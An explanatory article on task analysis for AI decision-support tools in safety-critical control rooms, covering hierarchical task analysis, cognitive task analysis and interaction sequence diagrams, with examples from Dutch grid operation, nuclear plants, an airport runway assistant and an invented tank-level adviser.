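# Task analysis of human-AI interaction in safety-critical control rooms

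## Why AI in a control room needs its own task analysis

In a control room, a few people use instruments to supervise a large physical process, such as a reactor, a chemical plant, a power grid or the air traffic around an airport. Task analysis is a systematic description of the actions, information and communication that people and machines need to reach a goal. Engineers use it to design the work in control rooms and to find where a mistake could become dangerous. An AI assistant complicates this description because it can propose actions, revise them while the operator is busy and, in some designs, carry them out.

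*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a control room at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. The desks all face a shared wall of displays showing network maps, line loadings, incoming alarms, weather and electricity prices. Each operator looks after one region and has six more screens at the desk. A senior operator sits in the middle, oversees the whole grid and takes over the harder problems. Procedures limit what anyone may do, depending on the state of the grid. In the "alert" state, operators ask power producers to reduce output and can pay for the reduction if a producer refuses, while in an emergency they order the reduction.

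The process continues while operators think. During Koster's visit, the load on one branch of the network rose to 110 per cent. The operator held off and checked the forecast, which showed no overload. At 120 per cent the alarms came in. He simulated two ways of re-routing the power, but neither was good enough. Arranging for producers to cut their output would have taken too long, so he had a section of the network isolated. This ended the overload but left the grid without its usual reserve if another component failed. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output and, while he waited, traced the cause to a plant that had declared zero output but was delivering 70 megawatts.

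Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for an operator's ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and project what comes next. Koster's operators had to build this awareness by forming a guess about the grid and checking it in one separate tool after another.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines safety-critical industries as those where the harm may be death or serious injury, serious environmental damage, or damage to plant and property. The missing reserve was a hazard that the operator knowingly accepted for a while. Hazard analysis is the search for such conditions, and for ways to prevent or contain them, before they cause harm. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) quotes the three questions the US nuclear regulator uses to define risk: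 what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Hazard analysis needs the written description of the work that task analysis provides. To work out what happens when a message arrives late, for example, analysts need a record of who sends it, who needs it and what that person does next.

### What AI does in control rooms today

Bye, who works at the Halden research project in Norway, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, including the human operators. The AI he reports in use in the nuclear industry is outside this loop. Machine learning helps engineers judge when equipment needs maintenance, and large language models help them search and sort reports of past events. These users have time to check the output. But if a plant connected the event-report search to a screen that advises operators online, the same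 software would be inside the loop, and Bye would have regulators treat it as such.

Electricity companies use AI for similar tasks, such as forecasting demand and setting maintenance priorities (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Wilden reports that outputs that are inconsistent or can't be audited hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

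The best-documented tool inside a control room is TenneT's GridOptions. *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recommends ways of switching the network to relieve congestion, the condition in which power flows approach or exceed what the lines can carry. The first version covered nine substations in one part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Operators check the next day's grid the evening before, so about an hour of computing was acceptable. The software estimates the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the switches, discards most arrangements, and combines the rest into day-long plans. It does this with a shortest-path search, in which switching actions and heavy line loadings both add to the length of a path. It repeats the search under many different weightings of these factors, keeps some 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another, and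 checks them in the simulator that operators already use. The operator then chooses a plan. The paper reports that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

It is not certain that GridOptions was the first AI decision-support tool in a power-grid control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first such tool that a transmission operator has deployed, but the paper's case study calls it only one of the first. Viebahn co-wrote that paper, but the original GridOptions paper, by him and his team, doesn't claim that the tool was the first. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found that tools for optimising network topology had not progressed beyond test environments or limited support in the control room. That finding is compatible with a small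 deployment like TenneT's, and it doesn't settle who came first.

The claim also depends on what counts as AI. Viebahn and his team list artificial intelligence among their keywords, but their method combines load-flow calculation and optimisation, and machine learning is only a possible way to speed it up later. A follow-up from TenneT and the software firm Artelys, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), still treats the task as optimisation, using exact enumeration and an evolutionary search. A definition of AI that includes this kind of search might also include older grid software, in which case there would be much earlier candidates for the first. The evidence so far supports "one of the first" rather than "the first".

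Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) state in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that AI for the cockpit and the air traffic operations room is still in research and development, outside live operations. They also make a narrower claim, that no AI system with a medium level of automation (a grade for how much of the work the machine does) is active in aviation. Neither claim is specifically about safety-critical work, and the narrower one does not rule out modest aids. They make both claims in passing, to explain why their worked example is a research prototype, the runway assistant, which proposes the order in which aircraft use a single runway. The claims are the informed judgement of specialists in July 2026, and the paper cites no survey of operations rooms to support them.

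Other work on real-time support is at a similar stage. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing such tools in the laboratory's operating centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. For nuclear control rooms, Bye suggests that AI might filter alarms during a disturbance, when so many arrive that they obscure one another, or help diagnose the state of the plant. He does not think the field is ready to put AI into the separate systems that shut a reactor down.

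### What changes for the analyst

Bye doubts that AI calls for new principles of safety assessment. He argues that the required reliability stays the same, as do the demands on how engineers verify and validate the whole system, whatever technology is inside it. This is a fair objection to a special standard for AI, but it leaves open what the analyst has to write down, which an AI assistant does change.

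A conventional alarm sounds when a measured value crosses a set limit, and one line in the task description covers it. Advice from an AI may need more than one line. Bye distinguishes machine-learning algorithms, which engineers can to a certain extent validate to give the same output for the same input, from large language models, which can produce false statements. An AI developer may be pleased with 94 per cent correct answers, but Bye writes that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An error rate of 6 per cent is 60,000 times that, although the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

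Stroeve and colleagues point out that a system with deterministic logic still behaves unpredictably in service because its sensors make errors. Two situations that look identical to an operator can differ slightly in the data, and that difference may be enough to reverse a recommendation. The analyst therefore has to describe the range of advice the system might give, including wrong advice, and what the operator would need in order to recognise when the advice is wrong. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to analyse. Stroeve and colleagues exclude them from their framework because such systems have no stable configuration to assess.

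TenneT faced a mild form of the variation problem and mostly removed it by changing the plans less often. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it on the real grid, so a fresh set of plans every day risked overloading them. In the first deployment, Viebahn and colleagues therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the team would refresh perhaps once a month after going through the new plans with the operators. This works for planning the evening before, but it would be much harder to do for an assistant that has to answer within seconds.

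Advice can also change halfway through a task. Suppose an AI recommends that the operator of a process plant close a valve, and the operator begins the checks required beforehand. New readings then arrive, and the AI withdraws the recommendation. Both the recommendation and its withdrawal may have been correct at the time, but the operator can still close the valve by mistake if they are following the earlier advice. Stroeve and colleagues include a distracted controller who misses a change of advice among their critical runway scenarios. A task description that records only the final recommendation would miss this problem.

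It also matters who starts an exchange. In the overload that Koster observed, the machines raised alarms, displayed values and ran the calculations that the operator requested. The operator did everything else, including noticing that the forecast didn't match reality. An AI able to act unprompted might point out the mismatch, criticise his plan or begin its own corrective action. That could have saved him a lot of searching, but it could also have interrupted him at a bad moment. Koster found that operators concentrate on the immediate problem during a congestion event, and that extra information about longer-term issues gets in their way. The analyst therefore needs to know, for each message the AI can send unprompted, what the operator is likely to be doing when it arrives.

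The team developing GridOptions reached a similar view. Viebahn and colleagues write that operators used to software that finds problems will not necessarily trust software that offers solutions, and that mapping the interactions between operators and tools in detail could help improve the design. They list this mapping as future work.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Much of the worry about the operator's role goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

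People are badly placed to monitor automation or take over from it. They cannot pay effective attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. If the designer chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person has no good way of checking its decisions in real time. Taking over is worse, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who has only been watching lacks the detailed feel for the current state of the process that comes from controlling it. Failures also tend to come in abnormal conditions, when the job needs more skill than usual. The irony is that the better the automation works, the less practice its operators get, and the more an organisation may have to spend on training them for the rare times they must step in.

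Bye asks the same thing about AI, namely whether people can still intervene after a long period of monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored could do so. He leaves both questions open and offers no data. He also suggests what he calls a wild idea, having a language model randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. In a live control room this would deliberately add a hazard, so the idea looks safer in a training simulator.

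It is debatable how far Bainbridge's argument applies to a tool that only recommends. A grid operator who chooses among GridOptions plans still assesses them and still arranges the switching. The skill at risk is narrower, the ability to devise a plan when the tool offers none. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against several options protects against relying on the tool too much or too little. That is plausible, but the GridOptions paper reports line loadings and no measurements of how operators' decisions changed. Stroeve and colleagues cite a further irony from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, that the more intelligent an AI is, the more obscure it becomes and the less able people are to judge when to use it.

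A task analysis can make these worries specific enough to check by showing, step by step, what the operator still does by hand, what information would reveal a bad recommendation, and how much time remains to act on it. The analysts first study the job as people do it now to find the skills and unwritten checks it relies on. They then draw the exchanges between operator and AI in sequence, marking who has authority at each step and how long each response takes. They use this record to predict likely human errors and to look for hazards in each exchange and in the control of the process as a whole. They test the predictions with real operators in a simulator before the organisation decides whether to put the assistant into the control room.

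## Studying the existing work and choosing the tasks to analyse

Analysts usually start by describing the present job in a hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which breaks a goal into subgoals and operations, with plans for when to do each one. Its inventors introduced the method in 1967 to work out what training a job required. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists later uses, including interface design, workload assessment and error prediction. HTA suits work with an AI because either a person or a machine can perform an operation.

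### Breaking a goal into operations

The analyst states the overall goal, lists the subgoals that together achieve it, writes a plan for them and checks that nothing is missing. The analyst then does the same for each subgoal. The smallest unit is the operation, which Annett's *Hierarchical Task Analysis* defines by a goal, an input that triggers it, an action that attains the goal and feedback that ends it. For "close the inlet valve", the input might be a high level reading, the action a command on the screen, and the feedback an indicator that changes to "closed". If the analyst can't name the feedback, the system may have a weakness, because the operator would have no way to tell whether the valve had moved.

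Take an invented plant where a pump feeds a tank. If the level rises too far, the operator closes the inlet valve, but the pump will be damaged unless a recirculation line gives the liquid somewhere else to go. From the written procedure, an analyst might draw up this HTA:

- **0** Keep the tank from overfilling. *Plan: do 1 throughout the shift. If the level is heading for its limit, do 2, then 3, then 4.*
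- **1** Watch the tank level.
- **2** Find out why the level is rising. *Plan: do 2.1 and 2.2 in either order.*
  - **2.1** Compare the flow into the tank with the flow out.
  - **2.2** Look for alarms on the equipment downstream.
- **3** Cut off the inflow. *Plan: do 3.1, then 3.2.*
  - **3.1** Open the recirculation line.
  - **3.2** Close the inlet valve.
- **4** Check that the level has stopped rising.

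Plans can also make operations conditional, repeat them, or have people do several at once.

Analysts could divide operations almost indefinitely, so they commonly stop when more detail would add nothing useful. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European aviation project, also gives a slightly more formal test, the P × C rule. The analyst multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost and stops when the product is low enough to accept.

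Suppose the tank team will accept an expected loss of £50 each time an operator performs an operation. They estimate that operators forget the recirculation line once in 1,000 occasions, and that a ruined pump costs £200,000. The expected loss is £200, so they examine operation 3.1 more closely. For operation 4 they estimate one misreading in 100, at a cost of £1,000. The expected loss is £10, so they stop there. But if operators forget the line only once in 10,000 occasions, the expected loss for operation 3.1 is only £20, and the team could have stopped there too. As the SafeTeam Consortium acknowledges, analysts can rarely do more than estimate the probability or the cost of an error. The rule is therefore better for deciding which operations to examine further than for showing that an operation is safe.

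The right level of detail also depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) use HTA to look for parts of a railway traffic controller's job that an AI could do in a way people would understand. They start at the bottom of the hierarchy and move up until they reach a unit with a clear purpose, inputs they can name and rules they can follow. Identifying the trains that a disruption affects at a given place and time is a good candidate, but selecting the best rerouting strategy is a poor one because it combines several actions and trade-offs. They have not yet evaluated the method in practice.

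### What the written procedure leaves out

An HTA drawn from documents describes the work as written. To find out how operators notice problems, assess them and decide what to do, analysts use a group of techniques called cognitive task analysis. Kovesdi (2023), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, proposes using these techniques to interview nuclear plant staff about what makes their current work difficult and what they would need from new technology.

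In an interview about critical decisions, an experienced operator recounts a real incident. The interviewer builds a timeline and returns to each decision to ask what the operator noticed, what else they considered and what a novice might have missed. An analyst could ask the grid operator whom Koster observed what would have made him act instead of waiting when the load reached 110 per cent. A procedure may give the limit without explaining what an experienced operator considers near it. The weakness of these interviews is that they rely on memory, and people tidy up a story once they know how it ended.

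Observation reveals habits that operators no longer notice, such as glancing at a neighbour's screen or calling a question across the room. It doesn't reveal the reasons for them, and an observer may wait a long time for a serious disturbance. Analysts can address both problems with a think-aloud session in a simulator, where operators say what they are looking at and considering as they work. This shows the order in which they seek information and the explanations they discard. Talking takes attention, though, and an air traffic controller can't comment while speaking to pilots, so the analyst may have to replay a recording and ask for the commentary afterwards.

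Analysts can set out the results as decision ladders, charts that trace the flow of information and the key decisions in a task. Kovesdi reports that analysts used them in a major safety-related upgrade at a US nuclear plant. They charted the decisions licensed operators made during particular plant disturbances, then used these to set criteria for testing the manual actions the upgrade affected. Cognitive work analysis is a broader approach that starts from the purposes and constraints of the work instead of the tasks. Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) found in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* that it complements HTA, and they argue for using both, which is sensible where a team has the time.

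Suppose observers at the tank find a step missing from the procedure. Between steps 3.1 and 3.2, operators radio a colleague near the pump to ask whether the recirculation line is open, because its indicator sometimes sticks. An AI that received only the indicator's signal could recommend closing the valve while the line was shut.

*AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post from the consultancy Human Reliability Associates, describes a real case of this kind. In it, Dominic Furniss recalls intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave urgent drugs without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke the hospital's rules, but for an experienced nurse and a fairly safe drug, waiting was often the greater risk. Furniss thought a new system could let the nurse record the drug as unprescribed and immediately alert a doctor to review it. The nurses told him this was impossible, because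 managers who learned of the practice would only clamp down on it.

The post is a recollection by a firm that offers this kind of analysis, and Furniss drafted it with help from the AI model Claude. The underlying research is more careful. In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied a 20-bed unit in an English teaching hospital. They held meetings and workshops roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019, and the project team included clinicians from the unit. Their method, FRAM, maps work as a network of functions to show how variation in one affects the others.

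Furniss and colleagues found that in emergencies a doctor might order a drug aloud and write the prescription later. When a continuous infusion was about to run out and no doctor was free, a nurse might continue it in anticipation of the order. The nurse then had the extra job of making sure that the written order followed. They warn that a system that blocked every drug until someone wrote a prescription could be disastrous in urgent cases.

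The research therefore confirms the practice and the reasons for it. It doesn't include the nurses' prediction about their managers, although it mentions that staff may feel uncomfortable admitting to such workarounds. It also gives no figures for how often the workarounds occurred. The study covered one unit, and a single nurse was the clinician most closely involved in the analysis, so we can't infer from it how common the practice is elsewhere.

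The study by Furniss and colleagues shows why analysts need to agree with management, before the interviews, how admissions of rule-breaking will be handled. Operators who fear punishment will describe the procedure rather than what they actually do. The researchers chose not to judge which departures from the rules were desirable. Analysts preparing for an AI can't avoid that judgement, because the new design will either allow a workaround or obstruct it.

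This fieldwork is necessary even when a system has performed accurately in laboratory tests. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers found the obstacles in the clinics' surroundings and working practices only when they studied the system there.

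### Adding the AI to the description

Now suppose the plant installs the plant adviser, an invented AI that recommends valve actions. The analyst revises the HTA, keeps the radio call and marks what has changed:

| No. | Operation | Who | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch the tank level and flows | Adviser | New agent |
| 2 | Recommend closing the inlet valve | Adviser | New |
| 3.1 | Compare the flow in with the flow out | Operator | Affected |
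| 3.2 | Check that the adviser has current readings | Operator | New |
| 3.3 | Accept or reject the recommendation | Operator | New |
| 4.1 | Open the recirculation line | Operator | None |
| 4.2 | Ask a colleague whether the line is open | Operator | None |
| 4.3 | Check that the recommendation still stands | Operator | New |
| 4.4 | Close the inlet valve | Operator | Affected |
| 5 | Check that the level has stopped rising | Operator | Affected |

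In the new plan, the adviser does task 1 continuously and task 2 if the level is heading for its limit. The operator then does tasks 3.1 to 3.3. If the operator accepts, they continue with tasks 4 and 5. If they reject, they return to the old method.

The adviser now does the watching, but the operator has eight operations instead of seven, counting the radio call in both versions. In a similar example from Human Reliability Associates, three human steps become seven steps, four of them human. In the tank example, nobody does the operator's old task of looking for alarms downstream, so the operator might cut off the inflow without learning that a blocked outlet had caused the problem. The designers could restore that step or have the adviser report the likely cause.

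This way of comparing the old and new work comes from the SafeTeam framework, which the SafeTeam Consortium wrote for designers with little or no training in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. In the first phase, the team draws an HTA of the current system. They give each person or machine a colour and tag each operation as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying out an action. In the second phase, they edit a copy of the HTA to fit the proposed design. They discuss, for example, how someone can still make a good decision when a machine now does the analysis that precedes it. They then move the new and affected operations into a table and note which depend on one another. In the third phase, they add possible risks and measures against them, using a list of questions for each type of operation.

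The framework's example is an assistant that predicts when an aircraft's approach to landing will become unstable. A false warning might make the pilots break off a landing unnecessarily, which carries its own risk, and a missed warning might make a dangerous approach look safe. In the table, the design measures for these false predictions are still "To be decided". The table also lists complacency in the pilot who monitors the instruments, with regular training as a suggested remedy.

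The SafeTeam Consortium hoped its framework would provide 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort, but did not measure either. It developed the framework alongside two aviation projects, and by September 2023 no one had tested the final version. The consortium still recommends bringing in human-factors experts where possible. For a plant where a mistake could cause a major accident, the framework looks most useful as preparation for working with those experts.

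### Choosing tasks and scenarios

A control room has too many tasks to study them all in detail. The energy industry calls the detailed study of the most important ones safety critical task analysis. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) covers this method. Kovesdi proposes choosing the tasks in stages. Analysts first define the main functions of the work, then identify the jobs that the new technology affects, and finally select the tasks with the highest safety or economic risk.

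Analysts can rank tasks by how bad the outcome would be if someone got the task wrong and nobody noticed. Closing the inlet valve with the recirculation line shut would rank well above a late check of the tank level. Time pressure can raise a task's rank. An operator with an hour before the tank overfills can question the adviser and telephone an engineer, but one with four minutes may struggle to make even the radio call.

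Analysts also choose scenarios, because the circumstances matter as much as the task. A shift change is an obvious one, since the incoming operator may inherit a recommendation that a colleague accepted but hasn't yet acted on. In the intensive-care unit, the shift handover also served as a safety check because staff went through each patient's prescriptions, infusions and results. If an AI began to write the handover notes, the analyst would need to find out whether anyone still reviewed this information.

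Control also passes from the AI to the operator, often at a bad moment. Human Reliability Associates suggest asking how hard it is to resume manual control, how much time the operator has and whether the situation has already deteriorated. Given Bainbridge's ironies of automation, the analyst should include a case where the operator has to step in after months of good advice from the AI.

Degraded modes, in which part of the system has failed and the rest keeps running, can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown. The operator knows to fall back on the old method if the adviser's screen goes blank, but if one flow meter freezes, the adviser may continue to give confident recommendations based on an outdated reading.

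At least one scenario should have the AI give a wrong answer while every component is working. Furniss repeats a second-hand account of an AI that searched incident reports for patterns and returned hundreds of glass-related incidents, when the reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts. An operator looking for missing or impossible values would not catch that kind of error. Another scenario should have the AI give correct advice that the person misses. Stroeve and colleagues already describe one for the runway assistant, in which the controller is distracted.

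The hardest scenarios to choose are those at or beyond the limits of what the AI can handle. They are rare and often arise from unexpected interactions. The National Academies found little research or guidance on how to analyse them. Asking operators about the strangest events they have dealt with is a reasonable way to start, but no list of scenarios will be complete.

### Where the hierarchy falls short

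Specialists disagree about how much an HTA achieves by itself. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), in its guide *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, says that HTA is mainly descriptive, is typically of little direct use for settling a design, and takes a lot of work for large tasks. The SafeTeam Consortium maintains that HTA is a form of analysis, because its purpose is to find and solve problems in performance. The tank example favours AHRQ's view, because the missing search for downstream alarms was noticed only when someone compared the two versions and asked what had been lost. Huddlestone and Stanton's *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* also identifies features of the usual notation that can make an HTA hard to construct and read.

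The bigger difficulty for work with an AI is that a hierarchy has no time axis. A plan can state that the adviser watches the tank while the operator prepares the valve, but it can't show which parts of the two activities happen at the same time. It also doesn't show duration, so the radio call takes up one line whether it lasts ten seconds or two minutes.

Messages are just as hard to see in an HTA. Under the SafeTeam rules, lines in the diagram connect a task to its subtasks, not tasks at the same level, so no line runs from the adviser's recommendation to the operator's decision. The accompanying table can record that one operation affects another, but it has no column for when a message arrives or what reply it needs. Suppose the adviser withdraws its recommendation one second after the operator completes check 4.3. The analyst can add "stop if the adviser withdraws" to the plan, but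 still can't tell from the HTA whether the operator would see the withdrawal before closing the valve.

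## Drawing the interaction sequence diagram

An interaction sequence diagram shows the adviser's withdrawal and the operator's valve command on one time axis. Each person or machine has a lane, and arrows between lanes represent messages. If the withdrawal arrives just after the operator's last check, the analyst can follow the operator's lane to the valve command and see whether anything before the command would make the operator look at the adviser's screen again.

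M. I. Kurke described the format in the journal *Human Factors* in 1961 as a picture of the information, decisions and actions in a system of people and machines. Most authors credit Kurke with the format, but the 1961 article's references include an earlier article, F. A. Brooks's "Operational Sequence Diagrams" from March 1960, and textbooks on time-and-motion study, a field that used similar charts for factory work. Kurke proposed using the diagrams to set requirements for a new system, divide functions between people and machines, work out the order of operations and evaluate equipment layouts.

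The format now has several names. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, call it an operations sequence diagram. Stroeve and colleagues call it an operator sequence diagram, and Stanton, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Operator Event Sequence Diagrams*, add the word "event". The charts also differ in detail, which matters more than what they are called. Some only show tasks in order, while others include team communication, a timeline and possible errors.

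An interaction sequence diagram can correct a designer's expectations about workload. Stanton and colleagues describe earlier diagrams that compared a cockpit with two pilots to a cockpit with one. The single pilot had less crew communication but more work overall. Diagrams of automatic emergency braking in cars similarly showed that drivers had more work when the system advised them or made the decision automatically than when they drove manually.

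### Lanes, symbols and time

The choice of lanes limits what a diagram can show. Stanton and colleagues used four for the moment when an automated car returns control to its driver: the driver, the vehicle, the spoken dialogue between them, and the environment. A control room diagram needs separate lanes for the AI and its screen to show a failure in the connection between them. Kirwan and colleagues considered what would happen if this connection failed in the runway assistant. New orders would no longer reach the controller's display, and the controller would not be told about the change.

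The process should also have its own lane. If a flow meter freezes, the actual flow in the pipe can differ from the flow in the adviser's calculation, and the diagram needs to show both.

Stanton and colleagues use six symbols within the lanes: a generic task, the receipt of information, a decision with two or more outcomes, an audio output, a display output and a manual action. Sending and receiving are separate events, so the analyst can show a message that is sent from one lane but never received in another. There is no symbol for storing information, and an analyst studying an AI assistant should add one. An operator who accepts a recommendation and then makes a radio call has to remember the recommendation during the call. The adviser may also hold the last reading from the frozen flow meter. In both cases the diagram should show what is stored, where, and what would replace it.

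Analysts can also record thoughts and calculations. The runway assistant's diagram included the controller's goals and situation awareness at each step, as well as the decisions and actions of both the controller and the software.

Time can run down or across the page. Stanton and colleagues run it down the page, so events at the same height happen at the same moment, while Kirwan and colleagues normally lay out a whole scenario on one line. Some diagrams show only the order of events, while others include a scale in seconds, which an analyst needs to work out whether the operator has time to respond.

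A diagram can show one event above another even when nothing in the system guarantees that order. *Message Sequence Charts and their Ilk*, a guide to a related notation from software engineering, gives the example of a cash machine. The chart shows the machine displaying "processing" before the bank confirms the customer's PIN, but the machine doesn't control how quickly the bank replies, so the confirmation could come first. The order hardly matters in a cash machine, but it affects safety in the tank example. An analyst who draws the withdrawal above the valve command has assumed the safe order, and should check what in the design would enforce it.

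Interaction sequence diagrams represent continuous activity poorly. Stanton and colleagues found that their diagrams modelled discrete events well, but say that steering, holding a speed or searching for hazards would need new notation. They also suggest giving a driver more than one lane, since drivers do several things at once. Control rooms present the same difficulty because much of an operator's job is watching. One workaround is to draw monitoring as a bar down a separate lane, broken wherever another task takes the operator's eyes away. The breaks show when the operator could miss a message on the screen.

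### Recording each message

An arrow shows that a message passes between two lanes, but the analyst needs to know more about it than that. For each message, the record should give the sender and receiver, the content, the channel, whether the receiver acknowledges it, and what the receiver does if it never arrives. For the invented plant adviser, three entries might look like this:

| Content | From and to | Channel | Acknowledgement | If it never arrives |
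|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet valve, because the level will reach its limit | Adviser to operator | Text on the adviser's screen | Operator presses "accept" or "reject" | Operator may not notice the rising level, since the adviser now does the watching |
| Recommendation withdrawn | Adviser to operator | The text disappears | None | Operator closes the valve on old advice |
| Is the recirculation line open? | Operator to colleague | Radio | Colleague answers | Operator calls again and leaves the inlet valve alone |

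The radio call is the safest of the three. If it fails, the operator knows at once because no one answers, and will naturally wait. The withdrawal is the most dangerous, because the adviser gets no sign that the operator has seen it. The designers could make the withdrawal a separate message, with a sound and a button to press, or have the control system reject the valve command until the operator has responded. The second option would be stronger, but it would also block an operator who had good reason to close the valve anyway.

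Teams are likely to leave the last column blank, because when a message fails to arrive, it often looks as if there was none to send. A controller whose display has lost its connection to the runway assistant sees the order of aircraft stay the same, as it would on a quiet afternoon. Kirwan and colleagues concluded that the controller should always be able to tell the status of the system and its connection. In the diagram, this means adding a regular signal that the system is working and a visible change on the display when that signal stops.

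The channel matters because the receiver may already be occupied when a message arrives. A controller who is talking to a pilot can still read a short line of text but will struggle to take in a second voice. A spoken warning works better when the controller is looking out of the window. The analyst can check for such conflicts by reading across the diagram at the height where the message arrives and noting what the receiver is already doing.

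### The runway assistant's normal sequence

The runway assistant comes from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project that developed AI for six uses in aviation. The others included help for a single pilot after a sudden shock such as a lightning strike, help for crews diverting to another airport, and a coordinator for drones and sky taxis. Pilots, controllers and other end users took part in the design. The assistant is a prototype for Alicante Airport in Spain and has not gone into operation there.

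Stroeve and colleagues describe the prototype's five modules. One moves data between the others. Another uses machine learning to predict how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, based on its type, position and speed. It chooses between two trained models depending on the runway direction in use. The developers trained these models on about 1,000 hours of simulated Alicante traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures.

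A third module calculates the order in which aircraft use the runway, based on the predicted landing times, departure slots, taxi times from the gates and the spacing aircraft need to avoid each other's turbulence. It uses mathematical optimisation rather than machine learning. The remaining modules write explanations, at up to six levels of detail, and run the display. Only the landing times come from a trained model, so a bad prediction can lead to a poor order even when the calculation is sound. To show this in the diagram, an analyst would split the assistant's lane in two.

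In Stroeve and colleagues' example, the plan is for one aircraft to land, for KLM321 to take off, and then for BAW412 to land. The controller sees this order as numbers on electronic flight strips, one strip per aircraft. BAW412 is approaching too fast. With time running down the page, the diagram looks like this:

| Step | Aircraft | Assistant | Flight strips | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
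| 1 | BAW412 is too fast | Receives its position and speed | KLM321 is 2, BAW412 is 3 | Plans to clear KLM321 next |
| 2 | | Predicts an earlier landing, finds the gap for KLM321 too small and calculates a new order | No change yet | No change yet |
| 3 | | Sends the new order and a reason | Numbers blink; a magenta box and an arrow show BAW412 moving up to 2; text reads "BAW412 approaching too fast" | May be looking elsewhere |
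| 4 | | | | Notices the change, reads the reason and decides |
| 5a | BAW412 lands, then KLM321 takes off | | Keep the new order | Follows the new order, using the display and the radio |
| 5b | KLM321 gets clearance to take off first | Registers the click and restores the old order | KLM321 is 2, BAW412 is 3 | Departs from the new order by clicking on KLM321 and clearing it by radio |

The assistant reorders the aircraft because the gap might otherwise force BAW412 to go around (abandon its landing and climb away) and KLM321 to abort its take-off. It can detect the fast aircraft's excess speed farther out than a controller normally would. The controller could reject the reordering and radio the fast aircraft instead.

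The software infers the controller's answer from what they enter on the display as they carry on with the job. There is no "accept" button to press, which saves the controller a step at a busy moment, but the assistant needs a rule for when the controller does nothing. In the prototype, the new order then stays on the strips.

### Where the controller and the assistant disagree

From step 2 until the controller notices the strips, the assistant's sequence has BAW412 landing second, while the controller still plans for KLM321 to take off second. Kirwan and colleagues value the diagram for exposing moments like this, when human and AI are "out of synch", and for showing where the design has to signal something to the human. The mismatch might last a second or two, but it could last much longer if the controller misses the signal, as some participants missed the arrows in an early round of validation.

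Suppose the controller has missed the advice and now clears KLM321 as planned, clicking on its strip and giving the clearance by radio. A controller who had read the advice and disagreed would do the same. Both paths through the diagram end in the same click, so the software can't distinguish a considered rejection from an unread message. In both cases it restores the old order, and the warning about BAW412's speed may disappear. The design team would have to decide whether the saved step is worth that ambiguity, or whether the assistant should repeat the warning when the click comes very soon after a change.

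The click and the radio call could also create a mismatch in the other direction, because the assistant receives the controller's decision through the click. If a hurried controller speaks first and clicks several seconds later, the pilot has a clearance during those seconds that the assistant's order doesn't yet reflect.

Sometimes the controller has information about an aircraft that the assistant lacks. Kirwan and colleagues drew a scenario in which a flying school begins training flights without notice. The aircraft appear on radar, but the system doesn't generate strips for them or include them in the order. The controller has to create the strips by hand and fit them in while handling the other aircraft. The team concluded that the assistant needed a function to organise strips that controllers add manually.

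At a shift change, the incoming controller starts with no mental picture of the situation and has to build one immediately, perhaps while the order is changing. The diagram for this scenario led the team to recommend adding a short briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist.

The controller and the assistant can also agree and both be wrong about the runway. In one of the critical scenarios that Stroeve and colleagues constructed, the assistant predicts that a waiting aircraft has time to depart before the next arrival and moves it to first place. The controller is distracted and misses the change. They look back at the strips, hesitate, and then clear the departure, following the displayed order. By then the arriving aircraft is close, and its crew has to go around. The order was reasonable when the assistant proposed it, but the controller acted on it too late. A diagram with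 lanes only for the controller and the assistant would show no disagreement here, which is another reason to add a lane for the aircraft.

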